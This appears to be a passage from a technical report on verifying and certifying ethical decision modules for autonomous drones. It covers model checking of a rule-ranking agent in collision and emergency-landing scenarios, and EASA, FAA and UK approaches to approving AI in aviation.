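The order matters in the head-on encounter. With 12 seconds left, the light aircraft begins to drift to its own left, which is the drone's right. The drone's software predicts that a right turn would bring the drone within 30 metres of the aircraft and that a left turn would leave 400 metres between them, but the left turn would break the turn-right rule.

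| Order | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| Rules as a hard filter | Turns right, and turns right again if the aircraft keeps coming |
| Rules as one concern among others | Turns left at once |
| Ethics after lawful plans | Turns right, waits to see whether this works, then turns left |

If the prediction is correct, turning left at once is clearly best. Ethan's order might lose five seconds on the failed right turn, leaving seven for the left turn, while the hard filter never allows the left turn.

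If the filter includes the rule against flying close enough to risk a collision, it will also discard the right turn. The drone then needs a default response, such as flying straight on.

Suppose a gust caused the drift and the pilot then turns right, as the rules require. The drone that turned left at once has moved to the same side as the aircraft and may have caused the collision it was trying to avoid. Under the other two orders, both aircraft turn right and pass safely.

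The turn-right rule works because each pilot can rely on the other to follow it. A program that treats a breach as a single minor violation leaves out the effect on the other pilot's decisions. That effect is a good reason to prefer lawful manoeuvres, but not to wait for one to fail before breaking the rule. It might be better to simulate the lawful manoeuvres first and break the rule only if the software predicts, with a clear margin, that none of them will work. If the margin is too small, a gust could trigger an unlawful turn, and if it is too large, the drone will react as late as Ethan.

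### Time limits, lost links and overrides

A monitor can set a deadline for the ethical module. NASA's ground-collision system predicts the available escape paths and calculates how long the aircraft has before it must take one. An ethical module could compare options until then, and the monitor would take over if the module had not reached an answer. ASTM says the appendices to its standard include an example of how to set timing and latency requirements.

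Under this arrangement, the monitor can override the ethical module. An ethical policy might let the drone cross the airspace boundary to avoid a collision, but a boundary monitor that doesn't take that policy into account would turn the drone back. Designers therefore have to apply the same priorities to the module and the monitor, or the drone may follow its ethical policy only when there is plenty of time.

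Losing the radio link affects the designs differently. In Sieber and colleagues' design, the operator cannot receive or answer a warning without a link. Their missions include a safe landing point for this case, but nobody can then judge whether it is still safe. An agent, an ethical layer or a set of monitors can keep working if its sensors and computers are on board. Skoog's diagram of NASA's later test aircraft labels its data links "non-safety critical", which suggests that its basic protection did not depend on them. NASA says an earlier goal was to fly part of a mission without a link or a safety pilot.

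When the link works, the remote pilot may disagree with the aircraft. Bremner and colleagues' robot disobeys an order if obeying would let a person come to harm, whereas Dubot's shorter list puts obedience first. In the head-on encounter, the pilot takes 2–3 seconds to react, and the gap closes by 150–225 metres before the order is sent. An order to turn right that was correct when the pilot saw the screen could be dangerous by the time the drone receives it.

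But the pilot may also know something the drone's sensors have missed, such as that there are children in the chosen landing field. Bremner and colleagues' layer would treat "don't land there" as an order, which ranks below the safety of people. If the sensors showed an empty field and a person near every other site, the drone would land among the children. Designers could avoid this by letting the pilot correct the drone's information as well as give it orders. If the pilot could mark the field as occupied, the same policy would count the children as people at risk.

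A designer could also accept overrides until the last few seconds and then block them, since a late order is likely to be based on outdated information. But this would also prevent the pilot from stopping a dive to avoid an aircraft that was only a false radar reading.

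## Proving that the module follows its policy, and testing the policy

An ethical module can fail by not following its ranking of harms, or by following the ranking and still behaving in a way that nobody wanted. Model checking can rule out the first kind of failure, at least for a small program, but the second requires a different kind of test.

### The proof for the head-on encounter

Dennis and colleagues checked Ethan in the head-on encounter. After the lawful right turn has failed, the agent has three plans left: turn left, return to base or make an emergency landing. The team let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so any plan might succeed or fail, and the model checker searched every order in which the agent might try the three plans.

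The team first had to give the agent some beliefs about its own choices. It recorded which plans were applicable, which it had already tried and which concerns the selected plan violated. A further rule let it deduce whether every untried plan violated something on a given list. Write φ₁ for the turn-right rule, φ₂ for the 500-foot rule, φ₃ for not hitting objects on the ground and φ₄ for not hitting an aircraft. With □ for "always" and B for "the agent believes", the four properties are:

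> □ ( B concern(φ₁) → B othersViolate(φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄) )  
> □ ( B concern(φ₂) → B othersViolate(φ₂, φ₃, φ₄) )  
> □ ( B concern(φ₃) → B othersViolate(φ₃, φ₄) )  
> □ ( B concern(φ₄) → B othersViolate(φ₄) )

In words:

1. If the chosen plan breaks the turn-right rule, every untried plan violates at least one of the four concerns.
2. If it breaks the 500-foot rule, every untried plan breaks that rule too, or risks hitting something on the ground or an aircraft.
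3. If it risks hitting something on the ground, every untried plan risks hitting something on the ground or an aircraft.
4. If it risks hitting an aircraft, so does every untried plan.

Together, the four properties mean that when the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious. The model checker explored 54 states and found that all four properties held. Each took between 21 and 25 seconds to check on a desktop computer.

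The second and third of these properties hold trivially, because only the emergency landing violates φ₂ or φ₃, and the agent leaves it until last, when no other plan remains to compare it with. The first would fail only if the agent turned left while it still had an untried plan with no violations, such as the lawful right turn. The fourth is the most useful, because it would fail if the agent returned to base when it could still turn left.

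None of them settles the choice between returning to base and landing. Ethan should return to base first, but a faulty agent that landed first would also satisfy all four formulas, since the plan it had passed over, returning to base, violates φ₄, and φ₄ is on every list. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of a similar kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. In this scenario, one that would catch the fault is:

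> □ ( B selected(land) → B tried(returnToBase) )

The formulas list the concerns in order of seriousness without using the program's rank numbers, which protects against mistakes like the reversed ranks in the printed brake-failure code. If someone reversed the ranks in the intruder code, the agent would return to base before turning left, and the fourth property would fail. If a tool generated the formulas from the program's rank numbers, they would have the same reversed order, and the check would pass despite the mistake.

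Writing such properties by hand is laborious. Mermet's *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* derives them from an ethical rule that ranks conflicting moral rules. The derived properties keep the protection as long as the ethical rule comes from the specification rather than the code.

Dennis and colleagues call their work on model checking ethical choices preliminary. They dislike including beliefs in the program that are needed only for the proof, because these could affect how the program runs. If engineers remove them before flight, the aircraft runs a slightly different program from the one that was checked. A richer language for stating properties would avoid the problem, but they considered that outside the scope of their research. They also left open how well the method scales.

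### Larger searches

The 2013 check used three fixed plans with fixed violations. In slides that cite the 2016 journal version, Dennis describes a more general search with anonymous plans. The model checker tried every combination of violated concerns and confirmed that the aircraft always selected the least unethical choice. This result is stronger because it doesn't depend on what a planner proposes in one emergency.

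The number of combinations grows quickly. With four concerns, a plan can have 16 different sets of violations, so three plans give 4,096 combinations. Ten concerns and five plans give more than a thousand trillion. Designers could avoid most of this work by checking how the agent compares any two plans, which takes about a million cases with ten concerns, and separately checking that it picks the winner.

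The same approach works for a separate ethical layer. Dennis and Fisher describe a check of the ethical layer that Bremner and colleagues built for humanoid robots. A program replaced everything around the layer and supplied two or three tasks and every possible comparison between them, such as whether one task kept the person further from danger than another. The layer chose a task that violated Asimov's third law only when every alternative violated the first or second law.

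Model checking doesn't always give this kind of assurance. Five of the six queries that Ghosh and Smith ran on their taxiing aircraft test only whether some suitable path exists, for example one that ends in take-off. A positive result shows that the aircraft can take off but doesn't guarantee that it will. The sixth covers every path, but concerns how far the aircraft travels.

### What the proof takes for granted

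Fisher (2015) points out that verifying a rational agent shows what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does. For the agent's choice to turn out well, its beliefs must be true, the labels on its plans must be correct, the planner must offer a good option and the ranking must be sound. The four failures below are invented, but each could occur even after a successful proof.

The first involves a false belief. Ethan's programs tend to assume that there is no problem unless the agent believes there is one. In the brake-failure code, the agent concludes that all is well unless it believes that the brakes have failed. In the intruder code, it concludes that it has avoided a collision as soon as it stops believing that an intruder is ahead. If low sun blinds the drone's camera halfway through the left turn, the agent loses its belief in the intruder, counts the manoeuvre as a success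 and goes back to cruising while the other aircraft is still approaching.

A wrong label can be just as dangerous. If a planner's map predates a new power line, the planner may label the field below the line as free of obstacles. The agent then correctly prefers the field to an empty road, and the drone flies into the wires.

The planner can also leave out the best option. Suppose a drone with a failing motor is 400 metres from a disused airfield, but the planner includes only registered landing sites. The agent selects the least harmful of the three listed sites, a supermarket car park, and the drone damages several cars when it lands.

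Suppose a drone's designers have ranked leaving the permitted airspace as worse than damaging property. To stay inside the boundary, the drone comes down on a greenhouse, although there is an empty field 50 metres outside the boundary. The drone has done exactly what its policy requires, and a model checker would confirm it.

Drechsler and Plump compare this limitation to the verification of computer hardware, where a proof covers the design as modelled but not errors in the model. A proof still narrows the search for faults. With the separate evidence programs that Dennis and Fisher proposed in 2018, engineers can prove that the agent follows its ranking and measure how often the labels are wrong.

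They have to combine the two results with care, because searching for the best site magnifies labelling errors, just as it magnifies errors in population maps. Suppose a program that looks for people misses them in 2% of occupied fields, and a drone has ten occupied fields and one empty road within reach. If the misses are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one field will appear empty. A verified agent will always choose that field over the road, so its chance of landing among people is also 18%, far higher than the measured 2% error rate.

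### Testing whether the rules are right

Dennis and Fisher (2024) divide the properties worth checking into two classes. The first is used to show that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, usually by showing that it always selects the least unethical action according to that theory. The four formulas for the intruder belong to this class. The second is used to test whether the designers have identified the right rules, by describing a situation and checking that the system does what people think it should. Dennis and Fisher say that the two classes correspond roughly to verification and validation.

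Their aviation example of the second class is the emergency landing with four possible sites, judged by the four general concerns alone. The model checker tried every combination of available sites, and Dennis and Fisher used it to confirm, among other things, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

With four sites there are 16 combinations, and the policy implies these results:

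| Sites within reach | Combinations | Where the aircraft should land |
|---|---|---|
| The empty field, with or without others | 8 | the empty field |
| No empty field, but the road, the field with power lines or both | 6 | the road or the field with power lines |
| Only the field with people | 1 | the field with people |
| None | 1 | no plan available |

A pilot or local official with no training in formal logic can read this table and object to it. In two of the six combinations in the second row, the aircraft can reach both the road and the field with power lines, and the policy has no preference between them. Someone who thinks the road is clearly better would see that the policy needs a separate concern for objects on the ground, which are at risk only in that field.

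If the people who wrote the policy also supply the expected answers, the test can expose consequences they overlooked, but it will not detect their mistaken judgements. The test would be more demanding if other people wrote down their answers before seeing the policy. The table also gets too long to read as sites are added, since ten sites produce 1,024 combinations.

Designers can state broader properties to cover many cases at once. For the smart home that would not evacuate, the developers tried to verify that it always evacuated people from a fire, day or night. A similar property for a drone would be that it never lands among people while it can reach an empty site, whatever the weather, battery state or radio link quality. Dennis also recommends "sanity checking" against overriding safety concerns and legal constraints.

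### Why a signature is not enough

Many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer, so developers often ask the people affected by a system which values matter to them and in what order. If the program states this order explicitly, those people can approve it. One could then argue that the program is correct by construction and that its ethics need no further verification.

Dennis and Fisher reject this argument because of the smart home case. The home's model looked straightforward, but its developers did not fully understand the conditions of double effect, so they failed to see that the home would leave people in a fire. Stakeholders not trained to work through the consequences of such rules could easily miss the problem too.

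None of the four concerns in Ethan's policy for the head-on encounter covers people on the ground, even though one of the agent's plans is an emergency landing. Someone could easily approve the policy despite this gap, because each concern is reasonable.

The planner labels plans using the concerns that the agent sends it, so it would have to count people as "objects" or leave them out. All four proofs could succeed in either case. Suppose the agent had to choose between landing on a shed and landing in a playground. The two plans would tie if the planner counted the children as objects, and the playground would look better if it left them out, because landing there would not hit any objects.

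A single scenario with people at one of the landing sites would have exposed the gap. Stakeholders should therefore see what the policy does in a range of emergencies before they sign it. It also matters who is asked to sign. Dennis lists identifying the stakeholders as an open question. For a drone, the operator and the authority are easy to identify, but it is hard to know who will be under the aircraft when it fails.

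### Learned sensors, planners and rankings

Neural networks and language models mostly affect the assumptions behind a proof. If a neural network is used to detect people in a field, the proof about the agent is still valid, but engineers can only estimate how often the network's labels are right. Dennis and Fisher warn that verifying systems learned from data gives probabilistic results that rest on quite strong assumptions. One is that the test pictures resemble what the camera will see in flight. For example, the success rates that de la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues reported in 2025 for four urban scenes are little evidence of how their method would perform at dusk or in snow.

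Planners that use learning or search are also hard to verify. The proof for Ethan avoids this difficulty by covering only the choice between the plans that the planner returns. This would work even if the planner were a large language model, because the search with anonymous plans doesn't depend on where the plans came from.

The same approach would not work for the system that Ortiz and colleagues tested in 2025, because its vision-language model ranks the landing surfaces itself. Drechsler and Plump, writing in 2026, consider it unrealistic to verify the internal workings of an arbitrary language model with current techniques. They recommend instead specifying the parts around it, such as its interfaces, its use of tools and the decisions most critical to safety.

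For a drone, the language model could propose landing sites and leave the final choice to a verified agent. A separate program should label the sites, because a model that mistakes a flooded field for grass may both propose the field and label it safe. The interface could also reject a plan unless every concern has a label, positive or negative, so that the agent doesn't treat a missing label as the absence of a violation.

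Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model might also translate policy documents into formal properties, which other tools would check for consistency and redundancy and human experts would then approve. Consistent properties can still be wrong, and an expert who approves a formula may misunderstand its consequences, just as a stakeholder may misunderstand a ranking. The experts would therefore also need to see the results in scenarios.

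A learned ranking is easier to check if people can read it. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher discuss GenEth, which uses machine learning to turn the judgements of professional ethicists into a rule for preferring one action to another. For a robot choosing between six actions, such as reminding a patient to take medicine or recharging itself, the rule divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions. A person could inspect all 13, and a model checker could test whether the robot follows them. Dennis and Fisher also warn that having 13 regions in even this fairly simple case left room for mistakes in stating or programming the rule.

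Learning during operation also makes it harder to prove that the module follows its policy. In *Reinforcement Learning at the Cognitive Level*, Sacharny, Henderson and colleagues propose that drones flying in marked lanes should learn to perform better in bad weather and congestion. The learning takes place inside a rational agent, at the level where the agent reasons about its beliefs and goals. If it changes how the agent selects plans, a proof completed before the flight no longer describes the program that is flying. Designers could limit the learning to choices between lawful plans and keep the ethical comparison fixed, so that at least the proof about the comparison would remain valid.

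### What simulation and statistics can add

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues argue that no finite model can represent the real world accurately, so model checking can't explore everything that might happen to an aircraft. Engineers can simplify the world for the proof, but the simplification will probably be wrong in some respect. They can also run many randomly varied simulations (Monte Carlo testing) and monitor the aircraft in flight. Fisher and colleagues say that keeping the different models consistent is still an open problem.

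Statistical testing has limits that are easy to calculate. If a system passes all of n independent tests, engineers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 ÷ n. So 3,000 simulated emergency landings without a bad choice would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones.

Whether a given rate of bad choices is acceptable depends on how often emergencies occur. If a drone has to make an emergency landing once in 10,000 flight hours and chooses badly in 1 landing out of 1,000, it makes a bad choice once in 10 million flight hours. That might be acceptable for a small delivery drone. But Fisher and colleagues give the usual limit for catastrophic failures in aviation as one in a billion flight hours. An operator would need to fly about three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate that rate by testing alone.

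A proof can reduce what has to be tested. For the wheeled robots that rescue "people" from a hole, Dennis describes a proof that if the robot can always find a safe path to a person it believes is in danger, that person doesn't fall in. The team also used a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance of a fall. Similarly, engineers could prove that a drone never lands among people if the labels are correct and an empty site is within reach, and then concentrate their tests on how often those two conditions fail.

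### Checking again after a change

An aircraft also changes after testing, as sensors drift, batteries age and mechanics replace parts. Fisher and colleagues propose a "self-certifying" system, which monitors whether it is still within the limits that its certification relied on. It should detect when it has left those limits, or is about to, and stop the problem from getting worse. The name is slightly misleading, because they don't expect the system to certify itself again.

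The agent relies mainly on a self model, which describes the aircraft's components and how each should behave, and a safety model, which describes the conditions for safe operation. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the agent can classify it as faulty and use other sensors. A sensor that reports on time but has lost its calibration is harder to detect, because the agent needs a description of plausible data.

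Fisher and colleagues illustrate the method with a drone's antenna. They use two formulas, where ◇≤1 means "within one second" and ↔ means "if and only if":

> □ ◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)  
> working(antenna) ↔ ( send(x, user) ∧ receive(y, user) )

The first formula requires the drone to send its status at least once a second. The second specifies that the antenna works if and only if the drone can both send and receive. When the drone detects damage to the antenna, a monitor infers that the drone can't send and reports a breach of the first requirement.

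That conclusion is too strong, because the second formula implies only that the drone has lost at least one of the two abilities. Fisher and colleagues allow for this in the next step, where the agent considers whether it has lost only reception and can still send its status. It might also find another way to continue safely. The last resort is an emergency landing, so an agent that accepted the monitor's first conclusion might needlessly bring a drone down over a town. Describing sending and receiving separately in the self model would prevent this false alarm.

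Fisher and colleagues suggest two further checks. Engineers could run a model checker on the whole system in a simulated environment where any component may fail at any time. After a repair or a software change, they could repeat the verification with a specification of the new component.

Dennis and Fisher (2024) make a similar proposal for a system that adapts its ethical policy to its users. After learning a new preference, the system would verify itself again against standard scenarios and raise an alert if the preference conflicted with ordinary ethics. Suppose a drone learns from its operator's overrides that the operator prefers it to land on roads, where a van can easily collect it. Rerun tests of the 16 landing combinations would show that the drone now chooses a road over an empty field, and the drone would report this before the next flight.

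Such checks are quick enough to run on the ground. At the speeds reported in 2013, checking the four intruder properties would take about a minute and a half. That is too slow for a head-on encounter that leaves 20 seconds, so the drone should not adopt a new preference in flight.

The landing test supplies the labels itself, so it cannot detect recognition errors. If a software update made the drone worse at recognising people, all 16 combinations would still give the expected results. Engineers would have to repeat the recognition tests as well. A drone that fails either kind of test also needs a fallback, such as the last version of the software that passed.

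## What certification authorities ask for

After engineers have formally verified and tested an ethical module, an authority must still accept it. Authorities have a well-tried method for approving airborne software, and a small module like Ethan's could pass much of it. The module's ethical ranking would be harder to approve, because the method depends on prior agreement about what the software should do.

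### How authorities normally approve airborne software

Before anyone writes code, engineers list the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one failed, and classify the result by severity. They then write requirements for each system and derive the software requirements from those. The main guidance is ARP4754 for systems and DO-178C for software. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes the DO-178 process as fully traceable, meaning that engineers can trace every requirement to particular code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

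The worse the effect of a software fault, the more evidence the applicant must supply:

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | every condition in a decision, shown to affect the result by itself |
| B | hazardous | 69 | every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | major | 62 | every statement |
| D | minor | 26 | the requirements only |
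| E | none | 0 | nothing |

Suppose a drone is required to start landing when its battery falls below 10%. A tester sets the battery to 11%, 10% and 9% and checks the response each time. If the code also starts a landing when the motor is hot, a reviewer will ask which requirement that comes from.

Ethan's comparison suits this method because its rule for ordering plans would serve as the requirement. The code is short, and engineers can test it with made-up plans and labels. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, also lets applicants use formal proofs as evidence, so model checking like that done by Dennis and colleagues could replace some of the tests.

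### Where an ethical module fits badly

DO-178C offers no way to decide whether protecting people should rank above protecting a power line. Applicants who follow the guidance for systems do have to validate their requirements, but engineers can usually settle a dispute about a requirement with a measurement or an accepted safety limit. A flight test can show how fast a flap should move, but not whether a drone should accept a tiny risk to a walker to keep a town's electricity on.

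EASA wants evidence that a machine-learning system is safe throughout its operational design domain, the set of conditions it is built to handle. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests dividing that domain into small boxes and checking how much data each one contains. Six quantities, such as height, wind and battery charge, with ten ranges each, produce a million boxes, and ten quantities produce ten billion. Because emergencies are rare, ordinary flights would leave most of the emergency boxes empty, and engineers would have to fill them with simulated data.

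An emergency may also take the drone outside its declared domain. If a designer declares that the drone operates with four working motors, the domain excludes motor failure, which is when the drone most needs to choose a landing site. The declared domain therefore has to include failures, and EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask whether an applicant's evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions.

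A module that breaks a rule on purpose is hard to test because testers normally treat a departure from the rules as a fault. If a drone turns left in a head-on encounter, where the rules require a right turn, a tester can't tell a justified breach from a mistake unless the requirement defines the exception. Even then, approval of the design doesn't give the drone a pilot's legal power to deviate. The officials who certify the drone would have to agree on the exception with those responsible for the rules of the air.

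Setting the module's level of rigour is also hard. A wrong choice could kill someone, which suggests a level near the top of the table. A manufacturer might argue for a lower level because the module acts only after something else has failed, but that argument is weak if the same fault can also make the module choose wrongly. For example, an electrical fault that forces a drone down may also disable the camera the module uses to locate people.

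Authorities can avoid these difficulties by approving a fixed response. In 2022 the FAA certified the Matternet M2, a small delivery drone. Under its airworthiness criteria, a drone that loses its command link must immediately carry out a safe action, which the applicant has chosen beforehand and described in the flight manual. The action may be a preset flight, a loiter, a landing or termination of the flight.

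### EASA's proposal and the AI Act

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and took comments until 10 February 2026. The proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk AI systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA also intends the proposal to be a common framework for all of aviation.

The AI Act affects drones indirectly. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. A drone manufacturer would meet these requirements by complying with EASA's rules rather than seeking separate approval under the Act.

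Under the original Act, the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products were due to start in August 2027. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to both the Act and the aviation regulation. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). EASA's timetable matters more for drones, because the requirements apply to them through aviation rules.

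EASA classifies AI by how much a person hands over to it. Here is how the levels would apply to a drone that has to make an emergency landing:

| Level | What the AI does | In NPA 2025-07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | marks people on the remote pilot's screen | yes |
| 1B | recommends one of three fields | yes |
| 2A | picks a field and flies there, under the pilot's direction | yes |
| 2B | shares the task with the pilot, who supervises | yes |
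| 3A | decides and lands by itself, though a person can override it | no |
| 3B | decides and lands, and nobody can override it | no |

At Level 1, a person makes the ethical comparison. For example, FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in an EASA competition, helps airline crews compare options and notice what they are unsure about, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

Besides excluding the higher levels, the proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA intends to add reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI later, as reported in Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposal therefore does not cover hand-written symbolic reasoning such as Ethan's. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from 120magl, a website on European drone rules, adds that the draft excludes systems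 whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that learn during operation. A module that can send a drone into a crowd might be excluded on the first ground even if it used machine learning.

The drone's choice of field fits Level 2 while the remote pilot can override it. If the link fails during the descent, nobody can override the choice, and the same program is doing what EASA calls Level 3B. To stay within the proposal, a manufacturer would probably have to make the drone switch to a conventional fixed response whenever the link fails. The drone would then be unable to compare fields at a time when the pilot couldn't do it either.

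Software used on the ground can raise certification questions too. EASA holds that an AI tool may not need qualification (separate approval as a tool) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A language model that translates flight rules into temporal logic might meet that condition if an expert checked every formula. If the team checked only a sample, EASA would expect the team to qualify the tool to a level that matched the risk.

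EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would write the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists the regulations EASA intends to amend, including the two main European drone regulations, 2019/945 and 2019/947. EASA did not include the proposal in the list of recent work it gave to a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026.

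### Is a hand-written ranking AI?

EASA (2026) has begun to explore what the proposal leaves out. On 3 June 2026 it released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which adds symbolic AI and Level 3, including operations in which the human user is absent. Comments closed on 12 August. The paper is guidance about possible future rules, and nobody has to comply with it yet.

Even with symbolic AI included, it is unclear whether Ethan is covered. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, explains that EASA distinguishes knowledge-based AI from traditional programs, whose rules are all written and traceable by people. In knowledge-based AI, a reasoning engine draws its own inferences from a store of knowledge. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence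 system* (2025) stress that the Act covers only systems that meet its definition, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people.

Ethan seems closer to a system that infers from encoded knowledge than to a traditional program, because it deduces beliefs and orders combinations of violations that its designers did not specify. It could still be called a traditional program, since the designers wrote every concern and every rank, and an engineer can trace the left turn in the brake failure to three numbers.

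Whether an authority treats Ethan as AI or as a traditional program matters because the ethics-based assessment is part of EASA's AI guidance. If Ethan were treated as a traditional program, the manufacturer would have to meet DO-178C but would not need that assessment. A drone that chose which field to crash in might therefore not need an ethics-based assessment, even though software that learned to assign airline crews to flights would.

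Treating the ranking as AI would add some useful checks. For machine learning, EASA expands the usual development process from a V shape to a W, with one half covering the data and training and the other covering the finished software. For knowledge-based AI, the applicant would have to show that the knowledge is correct, complete and representative. Ethan's policy for the head-on encounter might fail on completeness, because it includes no concern for people on the ground.

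Two further ideas in the draft would suit an ethical module. One is credit for a net safety benefit. An applicant whose system makes flying safer overall may be able to use an assurance level one step lower, except for the most catastrophic failures. A manufacturer could argue that a drone that compares landing sites imperfectly is still safer than one that drops where it is.

The other is delegated oversight, in which an independent system replaces the human overseer at Level 3. For a landing drone, this system would resemble a run-time monitor, and the authority would have to check that the monitor's priorities matched those of the ethical module.

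EASA expects evidence beyond good test results for learned components. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite set of tests can establish correctness for every possible input. One response is to prove properties of the network itself. Reluplex, an early tool for this, was used to prove ten properties of neural networks developed for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Those properties concern inputs like distance and speed, and it is much harder to write a formula for what a person in a field looks like in a camera image.

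### What the ethics-based assessment asks

The assessment is meant to find risks that an AI system creates for people. Waller, in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, lists the main demands. Applicants must avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, in both the data and the trained models. A Level 2 system must not encourage addictive behaviour, manipulate its users or risk making them attached to it. The system and the plan for using it must also have no "socially unacceptable characteristics". EASA's guidance also covers privacy, environmental effects and the loss of professional skills. EASA is moving some subjects, such as over-reliance on the machine, to its human-factors requirements.

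These demands about users make sense for an assistant that talks to a pilot all day, because a pilot who grows attached to it may stop questioning its advice. The demands are a poor test of how a drone chooses between two fields. A drone with reversed ranks could still meet them, since it could handle personal data properly and no user would become attached to it. The safety assessment ought to catch the fault.

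The bias requirement could affect flight decisions more directly. If a camera system recognises people in wheelchairs less often than people on foot, a failing drone will more often choose to land in a field with wheelchair users in it. An assessor could compare error rates between groups and find this before anyone was hurt. But the requirement concerns data sets and trained models, so it wouldn't obviously apply to a hand-written program that sent every failing drone to the same allotments.

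The demand that an aircraft have no "socially unacceptable characteristics" comes closest to a ranking of priorities. An authority could use it to refuse a drone that protected property before people, but it would be less useful for settling a dispute between two defensible policies. An applicant also needs to know how an authority would decide what society accepts.

EASA appears to recognise that the present list is not enough for greater autonomy. Guillaume Soudain, an EASA software expert, told Aviation Week (*Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*) that Level 3B would require "extremely powerful safety and security analyses and ethics-based assessment". For a drone, such an assessment would have to include the decisions it makes. Assessors could use landing tests like those of Dennis and Fisher and ask people outside the company to judge the results.

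### What aviation professionals told EASA

EASA surveyed aviation professionals in 2024 and 2025 about what they found ethically acceptable. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports their responses to eight hypothetical cases: monitoring a pilot's body, supporting a pilot who may have to abandon a landing, maintaining aircraft, allocating airlines to terminals, assigning crews to flights, recognising speech on the radio, the risk of losing skills, and working in a team with AI. Respondents rated how comfortable they would feel, how much they would trust the AI system and whether they would accept it.

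The 231 respondents gave an average rating of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. About 80% were men, 62% were between 40 and 59, and most had more than ten years' experience. Roughly a fifth worked for national aviation authorities.

Two thirds of respondents rejected at least one of the eight cases, but this is weak evidence of strong opposition because each person had eight chances to object. If everyone had a 13% chance of rejecting any one case, and the answers were independent, about two thirds would reject at least one. The average rating is a better guide, and suggests that people were undecided.

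Respondents were much surer that they wanted regulation. In the six cases for which Waller gives figures, the share who wanted rules ranged from 80.5% for allocating terminals to 98.3% for teaming with AI. Respondents also gave 2,395 reasons for not accepting AI. About 30% concerned the system itself, 28% its harmful effects on people, 11% the use of their data and 6% aviation safety.

None of the cases involves a drone choosing where to come down. Berlenga explains that the study treated AI as a tool and did not examine "the ethics of the AI itself as an artificial moral agent". The results therefore provide much evidence about working beside AI but almost none about how an aircraft should rank harms. The sample would also be wrong for that question, because the people most affected are those on the ground. EASA intended to run a second survey for the general public, which would be a good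 place to ask them.

### The FAA, the UK and the joint industry standard

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA plans to work within existing aviation requirements and start with lower-risk uses. The roadmap separates learned AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. A drone that adapted its ranking to its operator's preferences would count as learning AI. The roadmap's guiding principles concern safety and include no equivalent of EASA's ethics-based assessment.

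One of those principles is to avoid describing AI as if it were a person. This is useful for drones because a company's report that "the drone decided" to land in a playground can obscure the role of the people who wrote the ranking, drew the map and approved the flight.

The United Kingdom has relied on existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper gave them five principles to apply: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and contestability and redress. The UK CAA is responsible for applying them in aviation. Contestability and redress goes beyond what EASA asks about users, because it implies that someone harmed by a decision should be able to challenge it. For example, a person whose greenhouse a drone had chosen to hit could ask why it didn't use the empty field next door, though the principles don't specify what the answer should be.

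A joint committee of the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE has been developing ARP6983, also numbered ED-324, as a process standard for aviation products that use machine learning. 120magl reports that EASA's proposal is aligned with the committee's work. The standard should help a manufacturer show that a camera system recognises people reliably. It does not replace DO-178C when the ranking is hand-written, and neither document specifies what the ranking should be.

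### Certifying the machine in layers

*Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Michael Fisher and five colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers. The reactions layer handles fast, low-level control. The rules layer applies the explicit rules of the domain, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer contains broader, more abstract principles, often ranked by priority, for cases where the rules are not enough.

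In the head-on encounter, the reactions layer keeps the drone stable as it banks. The rules layer commands a right turn. The principles layer allows a left turn if turning right would cause a collision, because avoiding deaths takes priority over that rule.

Dividing the system into layers helps because each layer needs different evidence. Engineers can use established tests and analysis to show that a drone banks safely. They can use formulas like those of Webster and colleagues to check how it applies the rules. For the principles, they can prove that the drone follows its priorities, but an authority still has to judge whether those priorities are acceptable. Existing certification covers flight control well and leaves most of the rules and principles to a licensed pilot.

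The framework also lets an authority proceed gradually. It could approve a drone with the first two layers and a fixed response for everything else, and consider the principles layer later. But the layers depend on each other in flight. If a damaged motor stops the drone from turning left as quickly as the principles layer assumes, the drone can collide with something even when that layer's priorities are sound. The applicant therefore has to test the layers together as well as separately.

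### Who approves the ranking

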